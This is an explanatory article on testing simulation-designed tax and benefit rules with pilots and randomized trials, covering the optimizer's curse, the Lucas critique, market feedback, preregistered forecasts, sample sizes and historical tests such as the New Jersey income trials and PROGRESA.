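# Testing simulation-designed policies with field pilots and randomized trials

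## What a simulated policy gain consists of and what a trial can measure

Governments use tax schedules, wage subsidies and income supplements to raise money and to influence how much people work. Economists have long used computer models to estimate the effects of changing such rules. More recently, some research teams have also used computers to choose the rules. The team sets a goal, such as raising the population's average well-being, and an optimizer (a program that searches through possible rules) looks for the rule that scores highest in a simulator. The simulator is a computer model of a population and its economy, in which the people may be equations, trained learning agents or language models. The policy that scores highest is called the optimized rule.

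Before adopting such a rule, a government can test it on real people through a pilot, which is a small, usually temporary run of the policy, or a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets it. Either can show that a simulator was wrong, but only about some of the things that went into the score. Anyone who runs or judges a test needs to know which ones.

### How an optimizer picks a rule

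The search is a loop:

1. The optimizer proposes a rule, such as a set of tax rates for different income brackets.
2. The simulated people adjust their work and spending until their behaviour settles.
3. The simulator turns the outcomes into a single welfare score.
4. The optimizer compares that score with earlier ones, keeps the best rule so far and proposes another.

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) built this loop out of language models in *LLM Economist*. They simulate one hundred workers who choose their weekly hours, each with a short biography and a skill level that matches US census data. After 128 rounds, long enough for the hours to settle, a planner (also a language model) reads the past welfare scores and the best tax schedule so far, then adjusts the rates. Earlier, in *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used agents that learn by trial and error, and their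 search compared billions of designs.

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents test tax policies in a simulator before choosing one. Under a simulated epidemic, these agents reached a GDP 10.29 percent higher than agents that chose without the simulator. Both GDP figures come from the simulator, and any gain of this kind remains a simulated result until someone tries the policy on people.

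### Why the search finds the simulator's mistakes

Any simulator overrates some rules and underrates others. The optimizer ranks rules by score, which is the rule's true value plus the simulator's error, so the top-ranked rules tend to be those whose error raises their score. The article *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated without bias but with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. This overstatement comes entirely from selecting the highest estimate, and it grows with the number of options.

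Robotics researchers know the same trouble from training controllers in imperfect physics simulators. The controller learns to use the flaws in the physics, and may then damage the real robot. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the overstatement "simulation optimization bias". Write $J(\theta)$ for the true expected performance of a policy $\theta$, and $\hat{J}(\theta)$ for an estimate of it from a limited number of simulated worlds. Then

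$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat{J}(\theta)\right]-\max_{\theta}J(\theta)\;\geq\;0.$$

On average, the apparent winner's score is at least as high as the true value of the best available policy, and so at least as high as the winner's own true value. This holds even if the errors average out to zero.

Neither a very accurate model nor a check on fresh data necessarily prevents this. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) give an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. In a numerical version of it, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99 percent of the maximum dose, and then collapses to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly assigned doses fits a straight line from the origin. The line fits very well, with a typical error below 6 points, but it is highest at the maximum dose, so the optimizer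 selects that dose. The line predicts a benefit of 99.5 there, while the true benefit is zero. A second sample would give the same line and the same wrong prediction.

Bastani and colleagues then built an artificial version of a real problem, the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations so that more of them find jobs. They generated the data so that no assignment could beat a random one. A published method, which uses one fitted model both to choose the assignment and to score it, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. A gain scored this way is therefore weak evidence, because the method can show a large gain when there is none, though this doesn't prove that refugee matching fails in practice. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 relied on model-based scoring, and 35 of those scored the policy with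 the same model that had chosen it.

A simulated economy relies more on theory than these prediction models do and has much less data per component. The same mechanism should still apply, perhaps with more force, because historical data cluster around rules that governments have tried, while an optimizer can select rules far from them. The refugee example doesn't show how large the overstatement is for a given tax rule. That depends on how many rules the optimizer may try and how far they are from past experience.

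### The Lucas critique

Economists have worried about one such error since 1976, when Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that behaviour observed under old rules may change under new ones. People decide how much to spend, invest or work based on the rules they face and the rules they expect. A model fitted to past behaviour therefore reflects the old rules, and a good record of short-run forecasts doesn't show that it will hold under new ones, because those forecasts mostly test it while the rules stay the same. Lucas's clearest example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Forecasters treated the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects it to end next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas roughly calculated that a credit that is typically absent for five years and then present for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard forecast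 implied, and about seven times as much in an extreme case.

Zheng and colleagues write that their system does not suffer from this critique, since its agents adapt to every new tax schedule. Karten and colleagues make the weaker claim that letting simulated workers vote on the planner mitigates it. These replies partly answer the critique, because the agents, unlike a fixed equation, change their behaviour when the rule changes. But programmers still decide what the agents want, what they know and what they can do, and these choices govern how the agents adapt. In *LLM Economist*, for instance, a worker's pay is a fixed skill level times hours worked, so an influx of workers cannot push wages down. Zheng and colleagues warn that their conclusions are not meant for any real economy.

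### What random assignment measures

A trial replaces the simulated people with real ones. Each participant has two possible outcomes, one with the policy and one without it, and nobody can observe both. But if the policy is assigned at random, for example by lottery, the treated and control groups differ only by the policy and by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. The gap between the two groups' average outcomes then estimates the treatment effect, the difference the policy makes to the outcome.

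Reading that gap as the policy's effect on a whole country also requires assuming that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. Statisticians call this "no interference", or the stable unit treatment value assumption. It is often plausible in medicine, where one patient's pill usually has no effect on the patient in the next bed. For jobs and wages, its plausibility depends on how many people the policy covers.

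Wager and Xu (2020), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, explain why with a tuition subsidy, an example they take from the economist James Heckman and colleagues. Let $V(a,c)$ be the value of going to college when a degree adds $a$ to wages and costs $c$. A subsidy $p$ lowers the cost. If a few hundred students receive it, the wage premium stays at its old level $a_0$, and the trial measures

$$V(a_0,\,c-p)-V(a_0,\,c).$$

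If every school leaver receives it, more people graduate, employers need not pay graduates as much extra, and the premium falls to some lower level $a_p$. The effect of the national policy is

$$V(a_p,\,c-p)-V(a_0,\,c),$$

which is smaller. In a setting that Heckman and colleagues studied, ignoring the fall in the premium put the estimate off by an order of magnitude. The trial was no worse run for that. It answered a question about a subsidy that hardly anyone else receives.

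*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2023) generalizes this to markets in which people affect one another through prices. A standard trial recovers the direct effect, which is the difference between treated and untreated people at unchanged prices. It misses the indirect effect, which reaches everyone through the change in prices. Together, the two approximate the effect of treating everybody instead of nobody. To calculate the indirect effect, researchers need to know how far the policy shifts supply and demand, how much prices must move in response, and how those price changes affect people's outcomes. A trial too small to move prices can measure the initial shift in supply and demand, but not the effects of a price change.

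### The four parts of a simulated gain

Suppose an optimizer proposes Rule B, an earnings credit that tops up the wages of low earners. In this invented example, the simulator predicts that Rule B raises employment from 60 to 64 percent of adults and raises welfare by $600 per adult a year.

Scale matters here in the same way as for tuition. Suppose a trial gives the credit to 1,000 people in a city of one million adults, and employment among them rises by the full four points. That is 40 extra workers in a labour market of 600,000, and no employer will notice. Give the credit to everyone and the same four points mean 40,000 extra workers, enough to affect wages, vacancies and tax receipts. (A trial that packs its participants into one small town could disturb the market too, so "small" has to mean small relative to the market.)

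The simulated $600 has four parts:

| Part | Gain per adult a year | What produces it in the simulator | What an ordinary small trial observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct response | $200 | People change how much they work, with wages, prices and everyone else's treatment unchanged | Most of it |
| Market feedback | $250 | Wages, prices, jobs and taxes shift because the credit covers many people | Almost nothing |
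| Anticipation | $100 | People plan around a credit that they expect to last | Reactions to a credit with a known end date |
| Delivery | $50 | Everyone entitled to the credit claims it | Claiming with the help of trial staff |

A team with access to the simulator can produce such a split by switching channels on one at a time. It first holds wages, prices and taxes fixed, assumes that nobody plans around the credit, and has a realistic share of people claim it. This gives a gain of $200. Letting markets adjust brings the total to $450, letting people plan ahead brings it to $550, and full claiming brings it to $600. The order can matter because, for example, full claiming may add more once markets are responding. The team should therefore state the order it used and preferably try another.

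Attanasio and Blair (2018), in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, identify much the same gaps in what trials measure: market-wide effects, long-run effects, and the difficulty of running a policy at scale with limited resources. Anticipation poses a further problem because participants in a temporary trial expect it to end. A participant who knows that the credit stops after two years may work more during those years, or may decide that retraining isn't worth the trouble. Either reaction will be mixed into what looks like the direct response.

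Even a trial that measured the direct response perfectly would therefore leave two thirds of the simulated gain untested, because $400 of the $600 depends on channels the trial cannot observe. The 64 percent employment rate is for a country with all four channels at work, so employment in the treated group could fall short of it even if the simulator were right about everything.

The optimizer's score doesn't reflect any of this. A rival rule worth $550 a year in the simulator, with $400 of that from direct response, would have lost to Rule B, even though its simulated gain was only $50 a year less and an ordinary trial could have checked most of it. The simulator is probably less reliable on market feedback and expectations than on individual responses, which are much easier to measure. If so, the search will tend to select rules whose simulated gains depend on the less reliable channels.

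## Turning the simulator's claim into a trial that could refute it

An ordinary trial can't test the full $600 that the simulator attributes to Rule B, but it could refute part of that claim if the team works out in advance what the trial should show. The team first simulates the trial, then registers its predictions, then chooses the arms (the groups that receive different policies), and finally fixes the sample size. Some questions about a rule can be answered without a trial.

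### What a simulation can settle alone

Malcolm Torry, a British researcher on basic income, thinks this is true of many of the questions that governments run pilots to answer. His *Do We Need Basic Income Experiments?* (2021) argues for microsimulation, in which researchers code a country's tax and benefit rules into a program, run it on survey data from a representative sample of households, then change the rules and run it again. He calls this "effectively a pilot project run on the entire population" because the households are real. The results show what a scheme would cost, which households would lose money and how poverty would change. Torry would pilot only schemes shown by microsimulation to be affordable.

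For questions of that kind, Torry is right. A pilot with a few thousand participants would estimate the same figures less precisely than a large survey. It would also be hard to include the taxes that pay for the scheme. As he points out, governments find it very hard to change tax law for one community, and a trial in which some households lose money is unlikely to get political approval.

But the word "pilot" is too strong. He concedes that this kind of microsimulation gives only a "morning after" picture, in which everybody works as much as before. That assumption can affect even the cost estimate. Burtless's *The Work Response* reviews four American income trials that ran between 1968 and 1982. In the largest, in Seattle and Denver, two-parent families received about $2,700 a year more in payments than the control group, a third of it because they reported lower earnings. A calculation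 that held earnings fixed would have put the cost at about $1,800.

A microsimulation that allows for such reactions needs an estimate of their size, and a trial is a good source. Munnell's *Lessons from the Income* describes national simulations that took their work responses from the Seattle-Denver trial. After simulating a policy and piloting it, researchers should therefore simulate it again using the pilot's results. For an optimized rule, the concession matters more than the claim, because every part of Rule B's $600 depends on how people or markets react and none of it is morning-after arithmetic.

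### Simulating the trial instead of the country

Burtless ranks the estimates that came out of the income trials. The plain difference between treated and control groups is the most reliable and the least useful for predicting a national reform. National simulations are the most useful and the least reliable. A fair test has to compare like with like, so the team reruns the simulator under the conditions of the trial:

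- **Sample.** The simulated participants match the people whom the trial will recruit in income, family type and region.
- **Length.** The credit stops after, say, two years, and the participants know it.
- **Funding.** The money comes from outside, so nobody's taxes rise. The welfare calculation should still subtract the cost of the credit, or the trial will look better than any policy that has to pay for itself.
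- **Markets.** Wages, prices and vacancies stay where they are.
- **Help with claiming.** Trial staff chase people who forget to apply.
- **Control group.** Its members live under current law, with whatever other benefits that gives them.

For Rule B, this might give a gain of $230 per adult, made up of $200 from direct response and a little from the help with claiming. The rival rule from the earlier example, worth $550 nationally, gets $400 of its gain from direct response. The simulator therefore predicts that the rival will easily beat Rule B in a small trial, even though it loses by $50 nationally. A team that skipped this step would mistake that result for a refutation. A tie in the trial would count against the simulator.

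Current law can also change during a trial. *Graduated Work Incentives* (Watts, 1969) describes the plan for the first of the American trials, which began payments in New Jersey in August 1968. In January 1969, the state began paying welfare to two-parent families with an unemployed parent, at rates above all but the most generous of the trial's plans. This put the control group under a policy the designers had not planned for. A team in that position should rerun its simulated trial under the new law, changing nothing else, and register the revised forecast before looking at any outcomes.

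### Registering predictions with ranges

Registering means depositing a dated document that nobody can alter, along with the exact version of the simulator. Here is what one might contain for Rule B, again with invented numbers:

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Forecast for the trial | Registered range | Assumption in doubt if only this forecast misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entitled people who claim (treated group only) | 90% | 85% to 95% | How easily people learn of the credit and apply |
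| Employment | +4 points | +3 to +5 | Who takes or keeps a job |
| Average weekly hours, counting people without jobs as zero | +1.2 | +0.7 to +1.7 | How long new workers work, and whether others cut back |
| Annual earnings per adult | +$900 | +$550 to +$1,300 | What new workers can earn |
| Annual welfare per adult, after costs | +$230 | +$130 to +$330 | How income and hours combine into well-being |

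The team can't observe welfare directly and must calculate it from income and hours, so the registered document should also include the formula. The intermediate outcomes matter because errors can cancel out. If more people than forecast take jobs but existing workers unexpectedly cut their hours, total earnings may match the forecast even though the simulator got both responses wrong.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) describes a test in which researchers fit a model to the control group alone, use it to forecast outcomes in the treated group, and compare the forecast with what happened. Because assignment is random, a forecast error too large to be chance means that the model is wrong. If a recession arrives mid-trial, the team can reserve the right to update the simulator's starting level of employment from the control group, as long as it leaves the assumed responses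 to the credit unchanged. Todd and Wolpin add that the trial must measure the things that drive decisions in the model. If the simulated parents weigh childcare costs before taking a job, the survey has to cover childcare costs.

The ranges are easy to get wrong. Zellner and Rossi criticize one forecast that had no range at all in *Evaluating the Methodology of Social Experiments*. The forecast used the Seattle-Denver results to predict that one version of the policy, applied nationally, would cut husbands' work by 756 million hours a year. They calculated that the standard error would be only about 4.5 million hours if each husband's departure from the forecast were independent of the others', but 2.86 billion hours, nearly four times the forecast, if the correlation between husbands were just 0.01.

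The spread from rerunning a simulator with fresh random numbers understates the uncertainty in its predictions. Individual luck averages out over a large population, so the spread will be narrow. But a wrong assumption about how strongly people respond to pay moves every simulated person in the same direction in every run, so rerunning the simulator won't reveal the error. The reported range should come from varying such assumptions over plausible values, and preferably also from a second simulator that another team has built differently.

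### Choosing the arms

A trial with one treated group and one control group can show whether Rule B does better than current law under trial conditions. It says little about why, or about any other rule. Four comparisons cover most of what a team will want to know:

| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Rule B and current policy | The effect of the whole rule at today's wages and prices |
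| Rule B and a simpler rival | Whether the optimizer's version does better than an obvious alternative, under trial conditions |
| Rule B and a version that withdraws the credit faster as earnings rise | The response to keeping less of each extra dollar |
| Rule B and a version with a larger credit but the same withdrawal rate | Mostly the response to having more income |

The trial needs a separate arm for the whole rule because the rule's parts may interact. If the rule raises taxes for some people, few of them will volunteer to pay more. The team can compensate them with a lump sum, but the lump sum may affect how much they work, so the simulated trial has to include it.

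A team testing a bold policy could use a cautious one that is easy to test as its rival. To account for the later significance test when choosing a policy, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes weighing the policy's predicted gain against its expected z-score, which is the estimated gain divided by its standard error. In the paper's setting, where analysts judge a new policy on data from an earlier one, the policy with the highest expected z-score makes only modest changes to the earlier one. Raising the predicted gain further lowers the expected z-score.

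Arms that vary one parameter cost money, so most trials test a single design, as Todd and Wolpin note. But governments seldom adopt exactly what a trial tested. Burtless observes that no plan from Congress or a president looked much like the plans in the income trials. To forecast the effects of a rule that no arm tested, researchers need to know how behaviour changes as the parameters change.

The income trials are the best-known attempt to find out. They tested a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and withdraws part of it as the family earns. The payment is

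$$P = G - tE,$$

where $G$ is the guarantee, $t$ the tax rate on earnings and $E$ the family's earnings. Rossi and Rosenbaum (1983), in *First Negative Income Tax Experiment*, give the example of a $4,000 guarantee with a 50 percent rate. A family that earns $3,000 receives $2,500, and payments stop at earnings of $8,000.

Watts explains why existing data could not predict how much people would work under such a scheme. Few low-wage families had much income apart from their wages, so economists had hardly any examples of what such families do when they have it. The New Jersey team therefore planned to spread families over a grid:

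| Guarantee, as a share of roughly the poverty line | 30% tax rate | 50% tax rate | 70% tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 125% | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparing families along a row shows the response to the tax rate, and comparing them down a column shows the response to the guarantee. The final design had eight plans. According to Rossi and Rosenbaum, the designers left out the lowest guarantee with the highest tax rate as too stingy to be worth studying, and the highest guarantee with the lowest rate as too expensive.

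The designers used the Conlisk-Watts allocation model to decide how many families to put in each cell. It starts from an assumed equation that links work to the guarantee, the tax rate and the family's wage. Let $x_i$ be the list of values that enter the equation for one combination of plan and type of family, $c_i$ the cost of such a family, $n_i$ the number of them and $C$ the budget. The model chooses the $n_i$ that minimize

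$$\operatorname{tr}\left[W\left(\sum_i n_i\,x_i x_i^{\top}\right)^{-1}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i c_i n_i\le C.$$

The inverse matrix is proportional to the variances of the equation's estimated coefficients, and $W$ gives more weight to the coefficients that matter most for policy. The model therefore gives the most precise estimates that the budget allows. A generous plan costs more for a poor family than for a better-off one, so the model tends not to assign poor families to the generous plans.

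As a result, families on different plans differ in their characteristics by design, as *Experimental Design, the Conlisk-Watts Assignment Model, and the Proper Estimation* (Keeley and Robins, 1980) points out. Comparing averages mixes the effect of the plan with the effect of having been poorer to begin with, and analysts have to correct for this. Zellner and Rossi object that the best allocation under one equation can be a bad one under another, and say they know of no social experiment whose analysts later used the design equation. In Seattle and Denver, the model assumed that a treated family cost four times as much as a control family, but the actual ratio was 2.3. The tax rates there ran only from 50 to 80 percent, although researchers would have learned more from more extreme rates.

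If the simulator allocates the participants, the trial's design will depend on the assumptions being tested. Assigning participants with equal chances within each income group, and testing parameter values that are far apart, will lose a little precision if the simulator is right but keep the trial useful if it is wrong.

### How many people the trial needs

Let $p$ be the share of people employed under current policy and $\delta$ the difference that the trial has to detect. With a two-sided test at 5 percent significance and 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size), each arm needs about

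$$n=\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. The forecast in the table above is a rise of 4 points from 60 percent. It happens to equal the national forecast, which it needn't have done. Then $p(1-p)=0.24$, $\delta=0.04$, and $n$ comes to about 2,350.

A trial of that size has a good chance of showing that the credit has some effect, but a poor chance of showing that the simulator is wrong. If the true effect were 2 points, a typical result would be an estimate of 2 points with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.8, which contains both zero and the simulator's forecast of 4. The trial would reject that forecast only about 29 percent of the time. To reject it with 80 percent power, $\delta$ has to be the gap between the forecast and the true effect. Here that gap is 2 points, half the original $\delta$, so the trial would need four times the sample.

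| What the trial should rule out | True effect | $\delta$ | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 4 points | 4 points | 2,350 |
| The forecast of 4 points | 2 points | 2 points | 9,400 |
| The whole registered range of 3 to 5 points | 2 points | 1 point | 37,700 |

The last row shows the problem with a vague forecast. If the team had registered a range of 1 to 7 points, a true effect of 2 would lie inside it and no sample could refute the simulator. With good records of people's past employment, the trial can use a smaller sample. If past employment explains 30 percent of the variation in current employment, adjusting for it cuts the required sample from 9,400 to about 6,600. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals increases the required sample, often by a lot.

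By this standard, the early trials were small. The New Jersey trial divided 725 treated families among eight plans, or about 90 per plan. Analysts could learn about individual plans only by fitting an equation to the pooled data, so their findings about each plan depended on the equation being right.

The samples also shrank as families dropped out. Rossi and Rosenbaum report that the main New Jersey analysis used 690 of the original 1,216 families, or 57 percent. *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) describes another trial that started with 1,799 families and finished with 967. A team that expects to lose a quarter of its participants can recruit a third more to restore the precision, but the dropouts can still bias the result. Suppose the credit has no effect, and 60 percent of each group is employed. The treated people stay in touch because they are receiving money,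 but a fifth of the controls disappear, half of them with jobs. The remaining controls will have an employment rate of 62.5 percent, so the credit will appear to have destroyed jobs.

Tax or unemployment-insurance records are the best protection, because they cover people who have stopped answering surveys. They also reveal when participants understate their earnings to get a bigger payment. The team should also use records from before the trial to check that the arms matched at the start. The economist Craig Riddell later found that randomization had failed in two of the income trials, Gary and Seattle.

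With ten independent outcomes and no true effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 percent level is 40 percent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by ten, which raises the required sample size from 2,350 to about 4,000. Also, if the team registers twenty 95 percent prediction ranges, even a perfect simulator will miss about one on average. The team should therefore name in advance one or two predictions whose failure will count as refutation, and use the others to work out what went wrong.

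### Adapting the trial as results come in

Sometimes a government has several candidate rules and mainly wants to pick the best. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, designed a method for this called exploration sampling. The trial enrols people in waves. After each wave, the researchers calculate the probability $p^d$ that policy $d$ is the best one, and give it a share of the next wave equal to

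$$q^d=\frac{p^d(1-p^d)}{\sum_{j}p^{j}(1-p^{j})}.$$

If three policies have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, they get 46, 35 and 20 percent of the participants in the next wave. The leading policy never gets more than half, so its close rivals are still tested properly, while weak policies get few participants.

Kasy and Sautmann simulated exploration sampling on data from three published experiments. With ten waves, it picked the best policy in 99, 82 and 59 percent of runs, compared with 93, 75 and 53 percent for equal assignment. They also used it in India to choose among six ways of phoning rice farmers about an advice service. Over 17 waves and 10,000 phone numbers, nearly 40 percent of the calls used the most successful approach, a morning call an hour after a text message, and under 4 percent used the least successful.

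One of their theoretical claims, about how fast the expected loss from choosing a worse policy shrinks, was false. Ariu and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, and Kasy and Sautmann (2021) restated the theorem in a published *Correction*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) keeps their results on how the method divides participants and drops the false claim. The simulations and the Indian trial don't depend on that claim.

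This approach suits a tax rule less well than a phone call. The Indian researchers knew within a day whether a call had worked, whereas people may take months to change jobs in response to a tax rule. *An adaptive targeted field experiment* reports a trial in Jordan that offered jobseekers cash, information or psychological support. The immediate effects on employment were small, but after four months cash had a sizable effect on the employment and earnings of Syrian refugees. A trial that adapted to the early results alone could have assigned fewer people to cash before its benefits appeared. Adaptation works better for choices with quick outcomes, such as which letter gets people to claim the credit.

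Adaptive assignment is also poorly suited to refuting a forecast, because it may leave few people on current policy or on Rule B if either looks weak early on. A team that wants to adapt assignment and still test the forecast should reserve a fixed share of every wave for each of those two policies, and record every assignment probability so that the analysis can correct for the changing shares.

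The winning arm's result will also tend to be too high, just as the optimizer's top score was. Statistical corrections exist, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that they can add so much uncertainty that the team cannot tell whether the winner is worth adopting. A team with enough money and time can run a cleaner test by comparing the winning rule with current policy on new participants, then checking that result against the forecast.

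## How well models have predicted the results of trials

A team that registers a forecast for Rule B may wait years to learn whether the simulator was right. Until then, earlier trials offer some guidance. Economists have compared models' forecasts with trial results since the 1970s, starting with the American income trials, and researchers have recently begun to do the same with language models.

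### The held-out test

Researchers usually adjust a model until it fits their data, so a good fit to those data is weak evidence that the model is right. In a held-out test, they usually fit the model to a trial's control group alone, then check its forecast against the treated group's outcomes. The model must forecast a policy's effect from data on people who never had the policy, as a simulator must when it is used to predict the effect of an untried rule.

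In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin describe Schorfheide and Wolpin's theoretical argument for withholding some of the data from modellers. A policymaker hires two modellers and rewards them for how well their models fit. If the modellers see all the data, they have a reason to tune their models to it. In a numerical example, the policymaker runs the least risk by withholding half the sample and showing the modellers only the treated group or only the control group.

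Researchers can forecast how people would respond to a subsidy by studying people who never received one, as long as something else varies their circumstances in the same way the subsidy would. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, use wage subsidies as an example. A 20 percent subsidy turns a $10 wage into $12, so a subsidized worker on $10 faces the same choice as an unsubsidized worker on $12 with the same savings. Researchers can therefore forecast the subsidy's effect by comparing the hours of unsubsidized people at those two wages. They don't need to know the exact form of people's preferences, but they must assume that the people on $12 are no keener to work than the people on $10.

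Researchers can't fit a model to the control group alone when the policy confronts people with something new. If shame keeps some people from claiming a benefit, for example, the control group can't show how strong the shame is, because its members have nothing to claim. Researchers can instead fit the model to the treated group and test it on the controls. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan did this with a trial in 120 Indian schools, half of which checked teachers' attendance with cameras and paid them according to the days they attended. The model accurately forecast attendance in the other schools. The researchers then used it to design a pay scheme that would achieve the same attendance for 22 percent less.

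### Housing allowances in Pittsburgh and Phoenix

According to Todd and Wolpin, the economist David Wise ran the first held-out test on a randomized trial in 1985. He fitted a model of housing demand to data on families in the control group of a rent-subsidy experiment, then forecast the subsidy's effect on the treated families.

An earlier paper that he wrote with Steven Venti shows in detail how such a test can go. Venti and Wise (1982), in *Moving and Housing Expenditure*, used the Housing Allowance Demand Experiment, which followed low-income renters in the two cities from 1973 to 1977. Under one of its plans, a family received a payment only if it spent at least a set amount on rent, and many families would have had to move to qualify. In the model, a family moves if the gain from a more suitable home outweighs the cost of moving, which includes leaving friends and schools. Venti and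 Wise fitted it to 655 control families and estimated that the average family would give up $60 a month to avoid a move. They then forecast what the treated families would do:

| Outcome after two years | Pittsburgh, forecast | Pittsburgh, measured | Phoenix, forecast | Phoenix, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly rent | $118 | $120 | $141 | $147 |
| Families that moved | 39% | 41% | 54% | 65% |
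| Families that met the minimum rent | 53% | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| The same, among families that started below it | 22% | 32% | 31% | 40% |

The rent forecasts were close, but rent was easy to predict. When Venti and Wise simulated a similar plan for the Pittsburgh control families, average rent rose only from $121 to $124. A forecast of no effect would have come just as close to the measured $120. The last row is a harder test because those families had to change their behaviour to get the money. Those forecasts were nine or ten points too low.

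Venti and Wise attribute most of this gap to the trial. Families learned which plan they would get before they decided whether to enrol, so those who didn't want to move had little reason to join. Over a third of those who enrolled dropped out within two years. A rough correction for the refusals lowers the measured share of families meeting the minimum to 51 percent in Pittsburgh and 52 percent in Phoenix, close to the forecasts of 53 and 50 percent. Venti and Wise conclude that their model may be more accurate than the experiment.

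They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing where the forecast missed, and a team could excuse almost any failed forecast the same way. A team that expects some families to refuse or drop out should include this in the simulated trial before registering its forecast.

### PROGRESA and the school subsidy model

PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that began in 1997, paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. In the 1998–99 school year, the monthly payment ranged from 70 pesos for a child in third grade to 225 pesos for a boy and 255 for a girl in ninth grade. Together with some health and nutrition aid, the payments added about a quarter to the average family's income. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly chose 320 of 506 rural villages to receive it first.

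Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tested whether a model could have forecast the effect. (They published the final version in 2006.) School was already free, so no existing differences in fees could show how families respond to its price. But a child in school can't earn a wage, and children's wages differed from family to family. In a simplified version of the model, a family with one child compares the child's wage $w$ with the value it puts on schooling, which averages $\alpha$ across families and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The probability that the child attends school is

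$$1-F\!\left(\frac{w-\alpha}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A subsidy $b$ changes this to

$$1-F\!\left(\frac{w-b-\alpha}{\sigma}\right).$$

The subsidy therefore has the same effect as lowering the child's wage by $b$. Researchers who know how attendance varies with wages can estimate $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ and then forecast the effect of any subsidy.

In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from the age of 12, works for pay. The couple takes into account how these choices will affect the family until the wife is 59. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to data from 1,362 landless households in the control villages and pre-payment data from 1,949 in the treated villages. They held back the data on what the treated households did in 1998–99, the first year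 of payments.

The test could show little about children aged 6 to 11, because nearly all of them attended school anyway. For older children, the table gives attendance in the treated villages and the subsidy's effect, both in percentage points. The forecast effects are ranges because Todd and Wolpin forecast the effect for three groups that had not received the subsidy. The measured effects are ranges because Todd and Wolpin calculated them in three ways: by comparing treated villages with control villages, by comparing treated villages before and after the subsidy, and by combining the two comparisons.

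| Group | Attendance, forecast | Attendance, measured | Effect, forecast | Effect, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, 12–15 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Girls, 12–15, behind in school | 72.3 | 71.4 | 8.2 to 10.7 | 12.7 to 14.5 |
| Girls, 13–15, behind but past sixth grade | 58.7 | 51.5 | 16.2 to 25.9 | 7.1 to 21.2 |
| Boys, 12–15 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Boys, 12–15, behind in school | 72.9 | 71.6 | 10.6 to 11.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
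| Boys, 13–15, behind but past sixth grade | 66.7 | 58.3 | 13.7 to 19.0 | 0.8 to 5.7 |

The model's forecast of boys' attendance with the subsidy was off by less than a percentage point, but its forecast of the subsidy's effect was about twice the measured effect. The model had underestimated attendance in the control villages that year, forecasting 68.8 percent for boys when the actual figure was 72.5. Subtracting one forecast from the other gives an effect of 8.3 points for boys, compared with a measured 3.8, and 13.1 points for girls, compared with 7.9. The table makes the model look more accurate because Todd and Wolpin subtracted actual rather than forecast attendance without the subsidy.

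The estimate for boys, however, is too uncertain to refute the model's forecast. With 262 treated boys and 182 controls, a simple 95 percent confidence interval around the estimated 3.8-point gain runs from about −4.5 to 12, which includes both zero and the forecast. In the full trial, which also covered families with land, boys gained about as much as girls. The held-out test therefore supports the model's general prediction that the subsidy keeps a noticeable number of teenagers in school, but it is too imprecise to confirm the size of the effect.

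### The better schedule

The government had tested only one payment schedule. Mexican law forbade it to offer different schedules to different eligible families. Todd and Wolpin used the model to simulate others, following each family from marriage until the mother was 59:

| Schedule | Years of schooling, girls / boys | Finish ninth grade, girls / boys | Cost per family, pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
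| No subsidy | 6.29 / 6.42 | 19.8% / 22.8% | 0 |
| Original PROGRESA payments | 6.83 / 6.96 | 25.8% / 28.0% | 26,096 |
| Payments for grades 6–9 only | 6.67 / 6.79 | 26.2% / 29.2% | 15,691 |
| Grades 6–9 only, payments 43% higher | 6.97 / 7.07 | 29.3% / 31.8% | 25,193 |
| 5,000 pesos a year, no attendance rule | 6.41 / 6.53 | 20.8% / 23.6% | 237,000 |

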